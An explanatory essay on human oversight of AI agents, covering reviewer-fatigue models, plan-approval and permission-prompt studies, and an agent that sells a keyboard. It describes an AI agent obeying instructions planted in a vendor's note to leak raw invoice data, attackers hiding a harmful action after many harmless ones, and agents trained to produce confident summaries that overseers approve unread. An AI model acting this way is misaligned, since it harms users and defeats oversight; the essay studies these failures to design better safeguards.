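A digest keeps users informed only if it is short and they read it. A digest with forty items is no easier to follow than a log. Anything with a deadline before the next digest has to be sent sooner.

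### A reviewer who tires

It seems safer to ask too often than too rarely, because every question is another chance to catch a mistake. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, uses a simple model to show how this can fail. The reviewer in the model catches every dangerous request until reaching a certain capacity, and then gets worse with each further request:

chance of catching a dangerous request = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

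Here n is the number of requests reviewed so far and C is the capacity. If C is 25, the reviewer has a 90 percent chance of catching a danger at the 30th request and a 50 percent chance at the 50th. From the 65th request on, the chance stays at 20 percent.

In a hypothetical example, an agent proposes 100 actions, 10 of them dangerous. Software that estimates risk selects which actions to show the reviewer. It includes three of the dangerous actions when it can show only five actions in total, and eight when it can show 25.

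| Actions shown | Dangerous actions never shown | Dangerous actions shown but approved | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| 25 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 100 | 0 | 4.8 on average | 4.8 |

Showing the user all 100 actions is worse than showing 25 because a user who reviews all 100 approves almost half of the dangerous ones. But this depends on how well the software picks the 25. If it picked them at random, it would leave out 7.5 dangerous actions on average, and the user would be better off seeing all 100.

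Turan ran the model on 125 actions by coding agents, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. With a capacity of 25, the best policy was to ask about 64 percent of the actions, which let 42 percent of the dangerous ones through. Asking about every action let 57 percent through. The best policy still asked about most actions, so the model doesn't support asking about only a few.

An attacker could also exploit a tired reviewer by placing one harmful action after many harmless ones. In the simulation, this worked 40 percent of the time after 50 harmless actions if the software checked with the reviewer on 88 percent of routine actions. If it checked on 26 percent, the attack failed until there were about 100 harmless actions.

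These results depend on a decline that Turan assumed and did not measure in people. The formula also has no term for rest, and one person decided which of the 125 actions were dangerous. The least realistic assumption is that a fresh reviewer catches everything, since most of Anthropic's testers approved a planted dangerous command even early in a session. Asking less often saves attention, but fewer prompts did not make people stricter in the August 2026 study of a simulated day, so the remaining prompts also have to be worth reading.

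### Approving a plan before the work starts

Users do seem to read plans, since Claude Code users reject far more plans than permission prompts. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether involving people in an agent's plan helps them judge it. The study recruited 248 people online for six simulated errands, such as paying a credit card bill and booking a flight. About half could edit the plan before the agent started. Separately, about half could approve or correct each step as the agent carried it out.

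Participants said whether they trusted the plan, and they were right about half the time, whether or not they could edit the plan. At least 75 percent of each group judged the plan correctly on the three errands with good plans, but no more than 27 percent of any group did on the three with flawed plans. People mostly trusted the plan whether it was good or flawed.

Editing made all three good plans slightly worse on average. It helped with one flawed plan, in which the agent had combined two currency trades into a single step and would have carried out only one of them. None of the users who had to accept that plan got the right result, but 10 to 13 percent of those who could edit it did.

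Approving a good plan doesn't protect users if the agent carries it out badly. In a task involving a trip to Japan, the plan was correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Among people who supervised the steps, 22 to 23 percent ended up with a correct result, compared with 3 to 6 percent of the others.

The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than 2026 models, so flawed plans are probably rarer now, though people's tendency to trust a plausible plan may not have changed as much. Because every group judged a plan, the study can't show whether seeing a plan is better than seeing none.

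### Approval that shows the consequence

A permission prompt describes only the next action, which may look harmless even when earlier steps have made it harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". The agent follows instructions planted in a vendor's note and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient, and the request doesn't show what is in the file.

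An alternative design, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, repeats the user's original instruction word for word and shows the exact file and recipient. Text just above the buttons says that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would now go to the auditor. The user then decides whether sending it would break the instruction. These facts don't depend on the agent's own account, because they come from a monitor that records the agent's actions and traces where each file came from.

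The researchers tested it on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each of four interfaces. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Comprehension score | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
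| Details, original instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

The last two interfaces contained the same facts, so comparing them isolates the effect of the arrangement. After adjustment, the consequence version reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points. The plausible range ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more, so the arrangement may have made no difference. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information than the short description contained.

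People spent about twice as long on the consequence version of the prompt as on the short description. Prompts that describe consequences therefore make sense only for a few important actions.

The volunteers also had reason to be suspicious, because half of the requests were unsafe. In ordinary use, nearly all requests are harmless, and 12 decisions are too few to show whether people would stop reading. The consequence statement can also be missing when it matters, since the monitor missed about 11 percent of violations in a separate test. It works best for limits the user has stated. Maria never mentioned refunds, so software that worked from her instruction might not have shown the no-refund rate as a consequence.

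### Steps the user can inspect and change

*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) describes Pista, an experimental Excel agent that lets the user follow its work as it happens. It was built mainly at the University of Southern California, with one co-author from Microsoft. Pista pauses when it changes data or formulas, or when it makes a decision that affects later steps, then explains the step and shows the formula and the cells it uses. The user can ask a question, correct that step alone, or try another approach without losing the original.

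An early trial with eight people helped the researchers decide how large to make each step. Very small steps disrupted the work, and very large ones were hard to check. Highlighting every changed cell overwhelmed participants, so if one formula fills 500 cells, Pista shows the user the formula.

Sixteen people then did one financial task with Pista and a similar one with a version that made all its changes at once and wrote a summary. After each task, the researchers asked them to explain what the agent had done and why. The researchers then counted the relevant points in each answer, such as a step, a formula or the reason for a change. They made an average of 4.38 relevant points after using Pista and 2.94 after using the other version.

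This comes close to measuring what users know about an agent's activity, but the score measures how much people explained, not whether they were right. Pista had also just described each step to them, so some people may have been repeating its descriptions.

Knowing more did not clearly improve people's results. With Pista, they completed 53 percent of the subtasks and found an average of 2.12 problems per session, compared with 50 percent and 1.75 without it. One participant said that trusting Pista more meant they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" in checking it. If many users reacted this way, seeing the work more clearly could lead them to check it less.

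Sabouri and colleagues conclude that users should take part in decisions as the agent makes them instead of reviewing a finished product. This suits a tax return, which a person may be willing to work through for an hour, but not an agent that answers mail while its user sleeps. Such an agent could still use Pista's rule for when to pause, and wait for the user only at decisions that shape the rest of the task.

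### What people want an agent to tell them

For *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2026), researchers from Apple and Carnegie Mellon University reviewed nine agents that operate apps or websites and interviewed eight practitioners. They then questioned 20 users and observed them using what appeared to be an agent but was secretly a researcher. Each session lasted 90 minutes, according to a companion paper, *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (Liang, Barik and colleagues, 2025). Participants booked a vacation rental or shopped online, and some tasks involved errors or high risks.

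People wanted more control when an agent made purchases, changed account or payment details, or messaged others, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple studies what real users expect from AI agents* (2026). Those who didn't know a website well wanted more explanations and pauses, even when little could go wrong. People quickly lost trust in the agent when it made an assumption or an error without telling them.

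These wishes partly fit a policy of interrupting people only when they can still prevent lasting harm. People wanted control over messages to others, which are hard to take back. But a newcomer who wants to confirm harmless steps may learn to click through prompts before an important one arrives. An agent could explain those steps on the screen without requiring an answer, and prompt users only when they need to make a decision.

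The Apple study recorded what people wanted and how they reacted, but it did not test what they knew about the agent's actions. It therefore can't show whether giving people what they wanted would leave them better informed.

### How the studies measured knowledge

| Study | Design | People | Compared with | Result for users' knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Editing a plan | 248 | A plan that users could not edit | No better at judging the plan |
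| Hossain and colleagues | Approval by consequence | 80 | A full log with the same facts | Slightly better comprehension, possibly by chance |
| Sabouri and colleagues | Pausing at each important step | 16 | An agent that finishes and then summarizes | Fuller explanations, not scored for accuracy |
| Cheng and colleagues | Various controls and explanations | 20 | No alternative design | Not tested |

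The plan study measured how well the task went and whether people could judge a plan or result. People reported what they understood about the agent's actions only in the consequence and spreadsheet studies, and they did so during the session, while the work was fresh in their minds.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most research on human oversight is either conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks with indirect measures. None of the four studies in the table tested a digest or a notification, so the case for sorting news into interruptions, digests and records rests mainly on reasoning about deadlines and attention.

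### Whether agents wear down their overseers

The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that better screens may not be enough if using agents weakens the abilities people need to supervise them. Margaret Mitchell and Avijit Ghosh work at Hugging Face, and Samir Passi co-wrote the Data & Society study of oversight in a biology laboratory.

Some argue that current agents already make oversight difficult because users have to pursue a goal and supervise the agent at the same time, while plans, tool calls and requests arrive faster than anyone can review them. They add that designers tend to display whatever the agent is processing instead of what the user needs to judge it.

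Over time, users may become less able to judge an agent's work, because people keep their skills by practicing them and an agent takes away the practice. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an "irony of automation," in which operators lose the skills they need for the rare cases that the machine can't handle.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe how training could make the problem worse. A tired user may approve a confident summary because it is easy to skim. If developers treat approvals as a sign of good work, they may train agents to write more summaries like that, and users would then check even less.

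The paper's argument about current design is the best supported, since many studies show people approving requests and accepting results without careful checks. The evidence for lasting loss of ability is weaker because it comes largely from other uses of AI, such as writing essays with a chatbot, and from developers' descriptions of their own experience. The training loop is a plausible risk, but the paper does not demonstrate it.

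Mitchell and colleagues agree that better tools are necessary but point out that even a good explanation relies on a reader who can question it. They therefore want employers to schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks and have staff regularly work without AI. They also suggest planting known errors to see whether reviewers notice them. Maria has no employer to organize these measures and no colleague to take over her inbox.

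Some of the paper's other ideas would work at home. Before showing Maria an offer, an agent could ask for the lowest price she would accept, so that the offer doesn't influence her answer. She might find the extra question annoying, and the paper acknowledges early evidence that users may dislike designs that make them rely less on AI.

#### Leaving some work unreviewed

One reply is that people should stop supervising tasks that are easy to undo. Suppose Maria checks the 60 newsletters her agent archives each day. At five seconds each, that takes 35 minutes a week. If the agent wrongly archives one message a week and she needs a minute to find it, checking takes far longer than recovering the message would. Getting out of practice at archiving newsletters would also do her little harm.

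This is compatible with much of what Mitchell and colleagues recommend, including clear limits on what an agent may do without approval, so that people can save their attention for decisions that need human judgment. But *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that rollbacks, which restore an earlier state, may not work for agents that take consequential, irreversible actions.

How easily an action can be undone also depends on when the user finds out. Maria can restore an archived message with one click, but that doesn't help if it was her landlord's renewal notice and the deadline has passed. The effects on other people matter too. An agent can put a canceled dinner back on her calendar, but her friends may have made other plans.

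A series of harmless steps can also lead to a harmful one. In the invoice example, the agent could have deleted the copied rows at any time before it sent them to the auditor. The log should therefore include unreviewed work, and the harness still has to stop the agent before an action that can't be undone.

### The keyboard sale, redesigned

Matt Robb, for example, wanted Muse to deal with buyers for the keyboard he was selling, so a design that asked him about every message would have been useless. But he needed to know that a stranger was coming to his building.

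| What happens | What the agent does | What it costs Robb |
|---|---|---|
| Robb lists the keyboard | Asks for his lowest price and whether buyers may come to his home | About a minute, before he knows who will reply |
| Someone asks whether it is available | Answers and records the reply | He may not notice a wrong answer |
| Someone offers less than his minimum | Declines and puts the offer in the evening digest | He may lose a buyer he would have accepted |
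| A buyer wants to collect it | Asks Robb before agreeing or giving the address | An interruption, and perhaps a lost sale if he is slow to answer |
| The buyer changes the time or arrives | Notifies Robb at once | An interrupted evening |
| The keyboard sells | Records the sale, and the permission expires | He has to give permission again for the next item |

The request before the pickup deserves the most care because Robb can't take his address back. The Apple study also suggests that people want control over messages like this one. With an invented price, the prompt might read:

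> You asked your agent to sell your keyboard. A buyer will pay 12 dollars and collect it tonight between 8 and 10. **He will get your home address, and you need to be there.** Approve or refuse?

Robb would need perhaps half a minute to read the prompt, based on how long people spent on the consequence prompts in the study by Hossain and colleagues. If three buyers reached that stage, he would spend about a minute and a half reading the prompts.

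The harness could enforce much of this without a model. Robb had typed his address into a message template, so software could hold any message to a new person that contained the address. This check would miss an agreement to meet the buyer at a café, which a model would have to recognize.

Robb's minimum price is also hard to enforce. Software could block an offer below it, but a hint such as "he might be flexible" contains no number to check. Muse's mistake with his other item may have been such a hint. Fixed replies about price would prevent these hints, but the agent could then no longer bargain for him.

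If Robb didn't answer the prompt, the agent should tell the buyer that the pickup isn't confirmed and that he shouldn't set out. When the item is a cheap keyboard, losing the buyer is better than having a stranger arrive unannounced. Someone selling a car might prefer to set viewing hours in advance. That would reduce the risk of losing a buyer, but more people would get the address without the seller approving each one.

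Robb might also have approved the prompt without reading it. The notification at 9:15, when the buyer reached his building, would then have been his second chance to find out, but he wasn't available that evening and might have missed it too. Even so, with the automatic reply turned off, no false message would have kept the buyer waiting.
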